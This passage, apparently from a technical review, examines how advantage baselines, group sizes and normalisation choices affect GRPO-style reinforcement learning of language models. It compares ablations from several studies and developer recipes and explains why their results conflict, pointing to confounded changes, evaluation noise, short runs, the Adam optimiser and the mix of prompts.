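Khatri and colleagues varied the group size while keeping 768 completions in each step:

| Completions per prompt | Prompts per step | Fitted ceiling |
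|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 |

They describe the curves as essentially unchanged. The gap between eight and 16 completions is slightly wider than their margin of error, but there is no trend. This doesn't quite show that baseline noise is harmless, because going from eight to 32 completions lowers the variance of the advantage by about 10% but also cuts the number of prompts to a quarter. A small benefit from the lower variance may have been cancelled out by a small harm from having fewer prompts.

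In Lian's runs, groups of four completions clearly beat groups of two, but groups of eight were only slightly better than groups of four. The larger groups also used more completions per step, which would help even with a perfect baseline. *It Takes Two* (2025), which Lian cites, argues that groups of two work if the batch contains more prompts to offset the extra noise. Lian's groups of two did especially badly without a KL penalty.

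One of Hou's variants removes the baseline and reinforces only above-average completions. It finished no more than four points behind the best variant. Even this drastic change to the baseline had a limited effect over 80 steps, which leaves little room for a slightly more accurate baseline to improve results.

The cleanest test would borrow a design that Choi and colleagues used to measure gradient noise. Two runs would train on the same number of prompts and completions. One would compute its baseline from the other completions in the group, and the other from 64 extra completions used only for the baseline. Any difference in final accuracy would come from baseline noise alone. The difference should be largest with groups of two. If it has disappeared with groups of eight, better estimates of p are not worth pursuing at the usual group sizes.

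### What developers adopted

Mistral used the group mean as its baseline, then normalised the advantages across each minibatch. It also filtered out unanimous groups and dropped the KL penalty. *Magistral* reports ablations of the normalisation but not of the removal of unanimous groups. For code problems, Mistral's trainer picks up to 20 tests at random and runs the same ones on every completion in a group. All the completions are therefore subject to the same random choice, although a particular test may still expose a bug in one and miss a bug in another.

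ScaleRL handles advantages in nearly the same way and reports much fuller ablations. But both teams chose to divide by the batch-wide standard deviation after finding no real difference between the options, so their agreement is weak evidence that it works better.

Khatri and colleagues also reconstructed several other developers' recipes. MiniMax's M1 and DAPO drop unanimous groups. DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues trace to completions that ran past the length limit, not to the advantage formula. Z.ai, by contrast, stopped using groups for GLM-5.2.

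*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes OlmoRL, a method that adds later improvements to GRPO. Extending the 32-billion-parameter model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025. Few changes to the advantage formula have produced gains of that size.

### Why the results conflict

Many experiments change several things at once. In Lian's comparison, DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% on GSM8K and GRPO scored 50.8%, but the two differed in clipping, token weighting and the KL penalty. Dr. GRPO's original experiment changed both the treatment of length and the division.

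Changing one thing at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effect of a change can depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling of an early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference in the finished recipe.

Other settings often matter more than the advantage formula. Hou's 80-step runs all used the same model and questions:

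| What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Advantage formula, four variants | 49.7% to 53.7% |
| Method of handling outdated completions, four variants | 47.2% to 53.0% |
| Learning rate of 0.000003 | 45.4% |
| Learning rate of 0.00001 | 52.6% |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 | 37.2% |

If two formulas need different learning rates, a comparison at a single rate may only show which formula suits that rate.

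Chance can also produce gaps as large as the reported gains. When the Olmo team repeated its evaluations of the same models, scores had a standard deviation of 0.54 points on AIME 2024, even with 32 attempts per question, and 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If two equally good models were each evaluated once on GPQA, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Differences between training runs would add further variation.

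Those differences are greatest when correct answers are rare. Hou also trained the model on questions without instructions or examples, and an average of about 0.6 of the 256 completions in each step were correct. After 80 steps, one seed had reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%. With so few successes, what the model learned depended largely on which completions happened to be correct early on. The choice of checkpoint adds more variation. One of Hou's longer runs peaked at 55.3% and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other peaked at the last step.

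Short runs can also favour the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes performed better than others with little compute but levelled off at a lower performance. A study that stops after 80 or 200 steps mostly measures how fast a method learns at first.

The optimiser cancels some differences between methods. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices, keep a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and move the parameter in proportion to m/√v. If a method doubles every gradient, both m and √v double and the step stays the same. Adam therefore cancels the factor (G − 1)/G, along with most of the effect of any batch-wide divisor that changes slowly.

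With Adam, dividing by the batch's standard deviation is nearly the same as not dividing at all, so similar results from the two are unsurprising. Adam does not, however, compensate for a sudden change of scale or a change in the rewards' strength relative to a KL penalty. Only per-group division changes how much weight prompts get relative to one another.

Hou's runs with a faulty grader fit this account. Reversing 10% of verdicts reduces the expected gradient before normalisation to 80% of its usual size, but accuracy in the two runs rose by 91% and 106% of the usual gain. Hou attributes this to both Adam and GRPO's own normalisation.

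The starting model also matters. Wang and colleagues, Lian, Liu and colleagues, and the study of sample difficulty all used Qwen models, one of which improved by 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Even within the Qwen family, Liu and colleagues found that weighting all tokens equally helped base models but not models that had already been trained further. The further-trained models gained only about 2% from reinforcement learning, so no method had much room to stand out.

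Finally, the mix of prompts determines how much the methods differ. If every prompt had the same success rate, per-group division would only rescale the expected update. On a set limited to success rates between 20% and 80%, the weights that the division gives to prompts vary by a factor of only 1.25 when groups are large. If the set also includes prompts that the model solves 1% of the time, the factor is 5. Two papers can therefore both test the division fairly and still disagree, because one of them removed nearly all the prompts on which it matters.
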